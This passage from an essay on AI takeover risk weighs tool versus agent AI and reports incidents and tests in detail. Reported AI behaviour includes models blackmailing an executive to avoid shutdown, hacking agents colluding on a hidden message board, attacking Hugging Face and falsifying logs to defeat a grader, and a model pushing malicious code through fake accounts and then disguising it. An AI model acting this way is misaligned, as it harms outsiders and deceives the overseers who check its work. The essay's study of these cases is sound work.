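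Models also benefit from choosing how to work on a problem. Modern neural networks use *attention*, which concentrates computation on the relevant parts of an input. Other systems can decide how long to work on a question or when to look something up. Branwen adds that an agent can always do as well as a tool, because it can choose to do nothing except answer.

That last argument assumes the agent uses its extra options for the user's purposes. An employee with the keys to the safe can do everything that one without them can, but the employer is better off only if the employee is honest. The argument from learning is more persuasive, though most of Branwen's examples need very little access to the world. A model can use attention, for example, without access to a bank account. The chemist could also follow a tool's recommendation for each test and still need only about ten tests. Bengio and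 colleagues argued in 2025 that scientists can use probability estimates to design good experiments without training an agent to pursue discoveries.

Branwen answers that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its environment. Someone who lets a system choose its data will find it useful to let it run code, then search the internet, then order supplies. Each step improves its answers and gives it more ways to act. Even Google Maps changes traffic when enough drivers follow its directions, and it can make traffic in a district worse for everyone. Branwen used to consider the danger of goal-directed planning inside a tool mostly theoretical, but he took it more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent.

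### What might keep people using tools

Supporters of tool AI can reply that governments influence what is profitable. Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than a tool, but would carry a 1% annual chance of an accident costing $2 billion. The expected cost of accidents is $20 million a year, so society would be better off with the tool. But if the company has only $200 million to lose before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is $2 million a year, and it will choose the agent. A law requiring it to insure against the full damage would make the tool more profitable.

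That is the reasoning behind liability rules like those Aguirre proposes. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to use them will remain. Liability works best when the damage can be traced and someone can pay for it. It offers little protection against a catastrophe that leaves no courts, or against a foreign army that ignores the law, so Aguirre also wants limits on what anyone may build.

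A second reply is that many benefits need no autonomy. AlphaFold and DeepMind's hurricane model both leave the decisions to people. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) describes AI as the newest instrument for extending scientists' perception, with examples from his work at Google DeepMind in biology, materials science and mathematics. The reply is convincing when the main thing missing is a prediction or a design. It doesn't cover Amodei's virtual biologist, which is supposed to run the laboratory. Agents also produce some of the advice, such as the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

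Drexler proposes dividing such work among narrow services. Bengio and colleagues made a related suggestion in 2025. A general predictor that never acts could generate training data for a specialist AI, which might then surpass people in chemistry with no knowledge of hacking or persuasion. Such a specialist could not easily escape human control alone, but Bengio and colleagues warn that several with complementary skills might do so together if they were agents trying to preserve themselves. Specialization would also sacrifice some ability, since discoveries often come from combining fields.

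### What customers have bought

The market since 2025 has moved in the direction Branwen predicted. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. In a survey the consulting firm McKinsey published in November 2025, 23% of respondents said their organizations were expanding their use of AI agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said theirs had begun experimenting with them.

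These figures show strong demand for systems that carry out work, but they don't show that customers want those systems to work unsupervised. Many programmers inspect an agent's code before they use it, and software can test much of the code they don't inspect. Customers have been slower to trust agents where mistakes are harder to catch or undo. This fits Narayanan's view that companies still can't get a general-purpose agent that handles high-stakes work without people. If reliability is the remaining obstacle, though, demand for human review may shrink as agents improve.

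Agents are also appearing in science, which was supposed to be the best case for tools. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system, published in *Nature* in March 2026, that takes a research project from the first idea to the finished paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review for a workshop at a major AI conference in 2025. This is modest evidence of scientific ability, since workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them. The system is better evidence that researchers want to automate the whole process, including the decisions Zitnik would leave to people.

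LawZero's own plans also assume that people will keep using agents. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI will first be used to monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini, estimate the chance that an action will cause harm, and block it if the risk is too high. That would ease the speed limit, because software could check an action faster than a person could read a description of it. But a person would no longer make the decision. If agents began proposing actions that nobody understood, people would have to trust Scientist AI's estimates, and they would face Yudkowsky's problem of checking an answer they couldn't follow.

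## What AI agents have done so far when acting on their own

Companies have bought many AI agents since 2025, so there is now a record of how they behave when nobody approves each step. It covers whether agents are competent enough to carry an objective through many steps, and whether they keep to the objective and limits that people gave them. The takeover argument assumes a system that is extremely competent and does not keep to its limits.

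### Freelance projects and office work

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues published *Remote Labor Index*, a test built from freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The projects, which include animation, architectural drawing, game design and data analysis, took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to return a finished product. Human judges compare it with the freelancer's version, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they consider its work at least as good.

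The best agent in 2025 scored 2.5%, or one project in 40. Some agents handed in corrupt files or videos that stopped early, and others drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. In November 2026, 13 months after the 2.5% result, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 41.3% for it, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

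An agent that completes a 29-hour project works out its own steps, but a client chose the objective and wrote it down in full. The index also excludes jobs that require talking with the client or working in a team, which is often how people find out what they should make.

Hong's November 2026 test for Epoch AI used work that was harder to specify. Epoch's researchers took tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% of the way to that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

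That preference limits what an agent can achieve over weeks or months. If it can't recognize a poor result, it has no reason to change course, and later steps build on the mistake. Hacking gives clearer feedback, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and the agent usually finds out at once. An agent could therefore become dangerous at hacking well before it becomes a good researcher.

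### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025). In the best-known scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

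Lynch and colleagues varied the scenario to find out why the models misbehaved. Some models did so when the company's plans conflicted with the goal they had been given, and some did so when they faced replacement, even without such a conflict. Nearly all of them behaved well when they faced neither pressure. Telling the models not to misbehave in these ways made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

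One interpretation is that these models adopted an instrumental goal nobody had given them, which was to stay switched on. No one asked them to blackmail anyone or keep themselves running, and several wrote that what they were about to do was unethical. Another interpretation is that the models continued a fictional story the way a reader of thrillers would expect, since the researchers had put a threat and a guilty secret in the same inbox and made gentler options hard to find. The researchers acknowledged this problem and knew of no such case in real use.

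Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that it wasn't just playing along with a story, because then recognizing the story should not have made it behave so much better. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't control which belief the model stated, and whatever made it suspicious in some runs may also have made it more careful.

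### A break-in to defeat a check that did not exist

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face targeted a real company. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. To pass, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of characters as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some that were stuck on impossible exercises found a shared system where they could leave messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research helped carry out, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

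Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right string without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by submitting it. But their instructions said they would fail if they used any approach other than the assigned one, and they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a grader would check the record of their actions. OpenAI had not set up that check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to defeat it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

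METR had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. Most gave several. Ninety-seven wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

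Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. A handful considered alerting a person, but none tried. The agents also worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 succeeded in small tests. METR found that they were nearly always trying to fool the automatic grader and rarely wrote about deceiving people.

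One of the investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. There is a good case that OpenAI's agents showed agency. They worked together, studied the grader and interacted with Hugging Face without being told to by OpenAI and against their instructions, and they kept pursuing these aims for days as one approach after another failed.

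There is also a good case for calling the incident a product failure. OpenAI set impossible exercises, turned off the filters that block hacking and left open a channel between agents it meant to isolate. About 95% of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release. The agents' loyalty to one another may also have come from their training, since a researcher told METR that OpenAI had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

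California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The allegation has not been proven, but OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

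A court could find OpenAI fully responsible without deciding whether its agents had aims. Similarly, the owner of a dangerous dog is liable for a bite because the dog acts for itself and the owner was supposed to keep it on a leash. Kolt notes that AI agents have no legal personhood, and that holding people liable for what autonomous agents do can be difficult. Even so, laws in California and New York already refer to AI models engaging in conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, such as theft or extortion. The product-failure reading is right about who should answer for the damage, but it is less helpful for predicting what the next badly supervised agent will do, because that requires knowing what these agents were trying to achieve.

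The evidence on that point has gaps. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to seven questions. None of them covered how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model again. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that a report OpenAI could redact should not be called independent. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

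### Fake accounts and a real programmer

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that an agent in one of its own tests had targeted a stranger. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. To see the most the models could do, the institute gave them internet access and switched off their developers' cybersecurity safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

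In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. After someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

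The institute concluded that Mythos 5 did all this to finish the challenge. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, which makes the case resemble ExploitGym. But in other runs, agents went beyond what was permitted even though they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks can't fully explain the behavior.

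Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and found that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs. The institute accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior. It had given the model open internet access without monitoring the test as it ran, and had not told it to leave outsiders alone because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Those choices explain why nothing stopped the attack sooner, but not why a model would invent people to deceive a stranger when nobody had suggested it.

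Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas" and written that they were simulated. If it had good reason to believe this, it was mistaken about the facts and may not have intended to harm anyone.

### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by returning to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long jobs rely partly on a summary of their work so far. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator responded to all of the model's actions, so none reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers gave the model the same information and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

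With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. But with 16 pieces, it still attacked in every run. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. A direct order therefore reduced attacks far more than evidence that somebody would be harmed.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. If the mistakes were merely careless, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. The pattern fits what the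 researchers call motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue its task.

These results don't mean that Mythos 5 would nearly always attack people, because the replays began after it had planned the attack and prepared the code. In the original test, it stayed within bounds in 34 of 43 runs. The maintainer in the replays also really was simulated, so a model that noticed this would have had a better excuse for attacking. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often.

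Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Newer Claude models attacked less, and Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. This would be very good news if it came from better training, but Opus 5.5 also wrote more often that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Replays alone can't easily settle this, since a better-behaved model and a more suspicious one would both leave the maintainer alone.

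Four other incidents look much more like ordinary accidents, because people gave the models a false belief about their situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although most of those transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity to attack anyone.

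### Pursuing a goal until the task ends

These cases are strong evidence that current agents can pursue a goal persistently within a task, looking for another approach when one fails. They adopt aims that nobody approved, such as studying a grader or winning a stranger's trust, and they sometimes continue after writing that they shouldn't. This behavior meets the usual definition of misalignment and supports the takeover argument's claim that useful systems will persist when they meet obstacles. It also counts against the idea that an agent just does what its user asks.

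There is much weaker evidence that agents have aims that outlast a task. In both July incidents, the agents' unauthorized aims can mostly be traced to their assigned task. ExploitGym agents sought information about the grader to help them pass, and Mythos 5 tried to get its code accepted to solve the challenge. This explanation covers nearly all of the behavior and is simpler than a desire for power or survival, though such a desire could produce some of the same behavior.

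Several ExploitGym agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs so that the others could learn about the grader. One that had plenty of its budget left, but thought it had already disqualified itself, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that valued its own survival above all would not have reasoned like this. It is closer to the coffee-fetching robot, which protects its off switch only while that helps it finish its task.

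Helping the group is the hardest behavior to explain by the task alone, because it often did not raise the helper's score. Agents whose runs were ending also passed their work on to others. If the same model tried to help other copies of itself in unrelated jobs, without a call for volunteers on a message board, that would be real evidence of a lasting aim. The investigation did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. The agents' agreement isn't good evidence of a shared inner goal either, because they were reading one another's messages and many had faced the same kind of impossible exercise.

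It is also hard to predict what a far more capable system would do. These agents broke into a company's computers, but they also spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and one programmer kept the malicious code out of a project by refusing it. A more capable system might understand its instructions better and have no tendency to cheat, or it might cheat without making such obvious mistakes.

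Testing may not show which of these is happening. If later models recognize tests more often, good behavior in a test will be weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment, even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 also wrote that a real person was simulated.

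## Whether there would be time to correct mistakes

If tests can't reveal how a more capable system will behave, people may have to learn from its mistakes once it is in use. Engineers made passenger aircraft safe largely by studying crashes and changing the next design. This method works only if somebody notices the failure, people can still fix it, and they do so before something much worse goes wrong.

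Yudkowsky and Soares think people would not get a second chance with superintelligence. Developers can make and correct many mistakes with systems too weak to seize power, but a serious mistake with the first system that could seize power might leave nobody able to correct it. Developers would still learn from earlier mistakes, but those lessons would have to hold in a situation no earlier system had faced. The argument depends on the decisive mistake being permanent and happening before people have learned enough from smaller ones.

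### Motors, missiles and germs

Electricity gave people plenty of time to correct mistakes. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s. Owners first used one big motor to turn the same shafts and belts as the old steam engine. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Meanwhile, faulty wiring started fires and killed people, one building at a time. Insurers and engineers had a national wiring code by 1897, when few homes had electricity. An electrician who found a dangerous circuit could switch it off and replace it.

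A nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people within hours, and nobody could undo it. But a warhead in its silo does nothing until someone decides to launch it, so people have had decades to learn from near misses. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct line the next year.

Once a pathogen escapes, it can spread without anyone making a further decision. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about 1,000 in a month. There is no confirmed case of an engineered pathogen causing a pandemic, so the best evidence comes from accidents with natural ones. In 1978 smallpox killed Janet Parker, who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Health officials traced and vaccinated her contacts, and only her mother also fell ill. The officials already had a smallpox vaccine,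 but there might not be one for a new virus. A superintelligence might also anticipate efforts to contain it and evade them, which a virus can't do.

| | How fast harm could spread | Could people reverse it? | Who had to act, or would have to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification | Building by building, over decades | Mostly, by rewiring or switching off | Engineers, insurers, inspectors and owners |
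| Nuclear weapons | Within hours of a launch | Only before the launch | A few leaders and officers |
| Engineered pathogens | Over days to months | They could sometimes stop the spread, but not undo the deaths | Laboratories, then health agencies and the public |
| A superintelligence with aims of its own | As fast as software can copy itself, though physical harm would take longer | Only while they could still shut down every copy | The company running it, then anyone hosting a copy, perhaps against its resistance |

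A superintelligence that did what people asked would be much easier to correct, and most of its mistakes might look like faulty wiring. The last row describes the case MIRI fears, an AI that could multiply like a pathogen and also plan around the response. Unlike a virus, which can live in almost anyone, a very capable AI needs specialized computers, and relatively few companies own enough of them. Those companies could switch the machines off if they acted in time. This protection will shrink if later models need less computing power.

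### How a century could fit into a decade

The time available to correct mistakes also depends on how fast the technology changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, argues that AI could produce a hundred years of technological progress in under ten. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the paper estimates that the research effort AI could supply is growing about 25-fold a year. This is because the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold each year, and each unit of it does ten times as much work as the year before.

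Suppose AI systems come to do as much research as all human researchers. At these rates, a year later AI would do 25 times as much, and combined human and AI research would have grown 13-fold. Human research alone would take about 65 years to grow that much. Over a century of 4% growth, human researchers would do roughly 1,240 times as much research as in the first year. Doing that much in a decade would require an average of 124 times the first year's effort per year, and AI would pass that level within two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of these trends to slow as developers run into limits on power, chips and data. But even if AI research effort grew only fivefold a year, it would reach the same level in about three years.

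The weaker step in the argument is from research effort to progress, since experiments would still take time, as Amodei pointed out about biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development. Progress in the compressed century would therefore be uneven, and advances in hacking, which needs no laboratory, would probably come before advances in treating cancer.

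They illustrate how such a pace would affect decisions by imagining the years after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

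Human procedures would not speed up to match faster progress. The FDA, for example, must announce an advisory meeting at least 15 days ahead. If the world moved ten times as fast, those 15 days would bring as much change as 150 days do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that learning by trial and error over a human lifetime would be too slow, though they think AI advisers could help people decide, and they don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

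### A doubling at Anthropic

AI had begun to speed up AI research by late 2026. The nonprofit METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of the company's employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

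Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

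Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The acceleration is also easier to see in models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts METR's conclusion but notes that the public models alone could fit a steady pace with a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fitted quite well. A faster rate keeps reducing the time left to correct mistakes, whereas a jump reduces it only once.

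A doubling of progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Suppose half of the earlier progress came from better algorithms and half from larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress follows this rule:

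pace = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the pace without extra computing power therefore takes nine times the work. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and it rises to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

Such reports should be treated with caution. In a broader survey in May, METR (2026) found that respondents' median estimate was that AI made their work three times as fast, but they estimated that it multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that. Cotra's tenfold figure also depends on the square-root rule, which nobody has confirmed for AI research.

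Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company said on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, the company took nearly four months to announce it despite looking for the warning, and at twice the old pace, almost eight months' worth of progress would have happened in that time.

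### Far more code, a little more software

Outside the laboratories, large gains in one part of a job have produced much smaller gains in finished work. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied software developers who adopted successive kinds of AI tool. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but the developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. More new apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads did not rise to match.

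Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), a Chinese account of the study as it stood in June, shows how the gains shrank between writing code and releasing it. Developers who used agents alongside their own work produced 741% more lines of code, but only 65% more proposed changes and 20% more releases. People still had to review, combine and distribute what the agents wrote. The economists put the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's coding and this later human work at 0.25, where zero would mean that more of one could not make up for any shortage of the other.

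A standard formula shows how tight that limit is. Let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of human work that follows, both starting at 1, and suppose they matter equally:

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising C by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. The real weights may differ, but the example shows how a large gain in one part of a job can lead to a much smaller gain in total output.

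*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports the same obstacle in data from 718 companies. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of the code needed revision.

Spending on AI is growing much faster than this. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Companies are clearly buying AI quickly, but revenue doesn't measure how many have reorganized their work around it. In the McKinsey survey from late 2025, fewer than a quarter of respondents said their organizations were expanding their use of agents.

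### Why both measurements can be right

An AI company can start using a new model the day it works, without having to find a customer, retrain a hospital's staff or wait for a regulator. Automatic tests can also evaluate many of the company's experiments. The two sets of figures also measure different things. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, releases measure finished work, and downloads measure demand.

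AI research has bottlenecks too. In July, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implied about the company's research. If code is of little use without other work, the rise could mean that coding had become at least 23 times as fast and that researchers had moved most of their time to the tasks that were now slowing them down.

But the bottleneck seems looser than in ordinary software. If the formula with the 26% ceiling applied to researchers' work and experiments at Anthropic, no amount of AI help could have made algorithms improve more than 26% faster. METR's central estimate is far above that, although the bottom of its range is not. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly argues that the doubling counts against the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold back research, but that a shortage could still do so later.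 Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

### Which speed matters for which harm

For unemployment, lost skills and growing dependence on AI, the speed of adoption matters most. The city that lets its budget office decline does so over years, and other cities can watch what happens. If AI raises finished output by 30% while people still do the later steps, such as reviewing, governments have time to adjust, though perhaps not much if agents learn to review too.

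For a takeover, the speed of development inside the laboratory matters most. Slow adoption by law firms and hospitals would not delay one, because a misaligned system would need only access to computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still being evaluated and had not been sold to anyone. Slow adoption also would not delay a company or government that used an unreleased model to seize power, a danger that MacAskill and Moorhouse list separately from an AI takeover.

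Slow adoption can make misuse worse. A criminal can try a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may need months to repair a security flaw the model finds. Because the defenders in this case are the slow adopters, slow diffusion may not give them the time to respond that Narayanan and Kapoor count on. Giving defenders a new model before others get it would help if they used the extra time to repair flaws.

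### What would decide between them

People who expect AI to remain a normal technology can accept METR's figures and still reply that capability isn't power, because factories and weapons depend on contracts and construction, which move more slowly. There are also few laboratories, which means that far fewer people would have to act than in a pandemic. Some already want to. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Amodei urged the industry in September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic was nonetheless improving its own models at about twice the previous rate, so having few people to persuade has not so far been enough to slow development.

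The best reply from people who fear losing the chance to correct mistakes doesn't assume an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two or three times as fast even if it didn't keep accelerating, and thinks people couldn't handle that pace. People may already be too slow to correct mistakes. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorized message boards two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and people missed that chance to intervene.

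Some of this disagreement can be tested by measurement. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better models do more research work, more work adds to total research effort even if computing power doesn't grow faster, and more effort produces better models. If models improve greatly during 2027 but progress stays at about double the old rate, some bottleneck is probably limiting it. If progress reaches three or four times the old rate while computing power grows as before, the loop is getting stronger. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the answer may come soon.

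A laboratory could also test the second stage directly by giving some teams better models and others more computing power, then comparing their results. Such trials are becoming harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models speed developers up, but that its randomized trial could no longer reliably measure by how much. Kinniment and colleagues likewise warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

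The most useful measure of whether developers could correct mistakes in time would be the time from the first sign of a problem to a working fix, divided by the time between markedly stronger models. If a fix takes eight months and a stronger model arrives every four, each fix is ready only when the model it was made for is two generations old. Trial and error can keep up while the ratio stays below one, provided no single mistake is permanent. Companies could test how permanent a mistake might be by holding drills in which they try to find and stop every copy of an agent instructed to keep running.

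It would also help to know how much effort AI companies put into correcting mistakes. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

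## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

Building a superintelligence would carry some risk of a mistake that nobody could correct, however carefully companies worked. Whoever decides whether to build one has to judge how much of that risk the benefits could justify. Economists have approached this problem by putting income and years of life on a single scale, as government agencies do when they write safety rules.

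Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, applies the method to a deliberately simple choice in which a society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use makes people richer but carries a small chance of killing everyone.

### When to stop

Let g be the growth rate and δ the annual risk of extinction. If the AI runs for T years, then:

consumption = today's consumption × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

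Here e, about 2.718, is the base for continuously compounded growth. Once the AI is off, the survivors keep the living standard they have reached and face no further danger from the AI.

To compare the gain with the risk, Jones needs a dollar value for a year of life. American officials typically value the life of a 40-year-old at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that comes to $250,000 per year of life, or about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

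At 10% growth, running the AI for one more year gives people an extra tenth of a year's consumption in every later year. A 1% chance of extinction costs them 1% of six years' consumption, or 0.06. The gain is larger, so they should keep going. As they get richer, though, extra consumption matters less to them, and they would give up more of it for a year of life. They should stop when:

value of a year of life = g/δ

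In this example, that limit is 10. If the annual risk is 2%, the limit is 5, and since a year of life is already worth 6, they should never switch the AI on.

How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

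With γ = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, or when people are about 55 times as rich as today. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

| γ | Years to run the AI at 1% annual risk | Consumption afterward, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction | Years to run it at 2% annual risk |
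|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

Jones made up the annual risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the tradeoff. The advice is fragile when γ = 1, because doubling the annual risk changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

People with different incomes would also disagree about how much risk to accept, though the same decision would affect them all. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, so that person would accept an annual risk of 2%. Someone who consumes twice the average would value it at 13 years and refuse even a 1% risk.

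### Why unlimited wealth is worth so little

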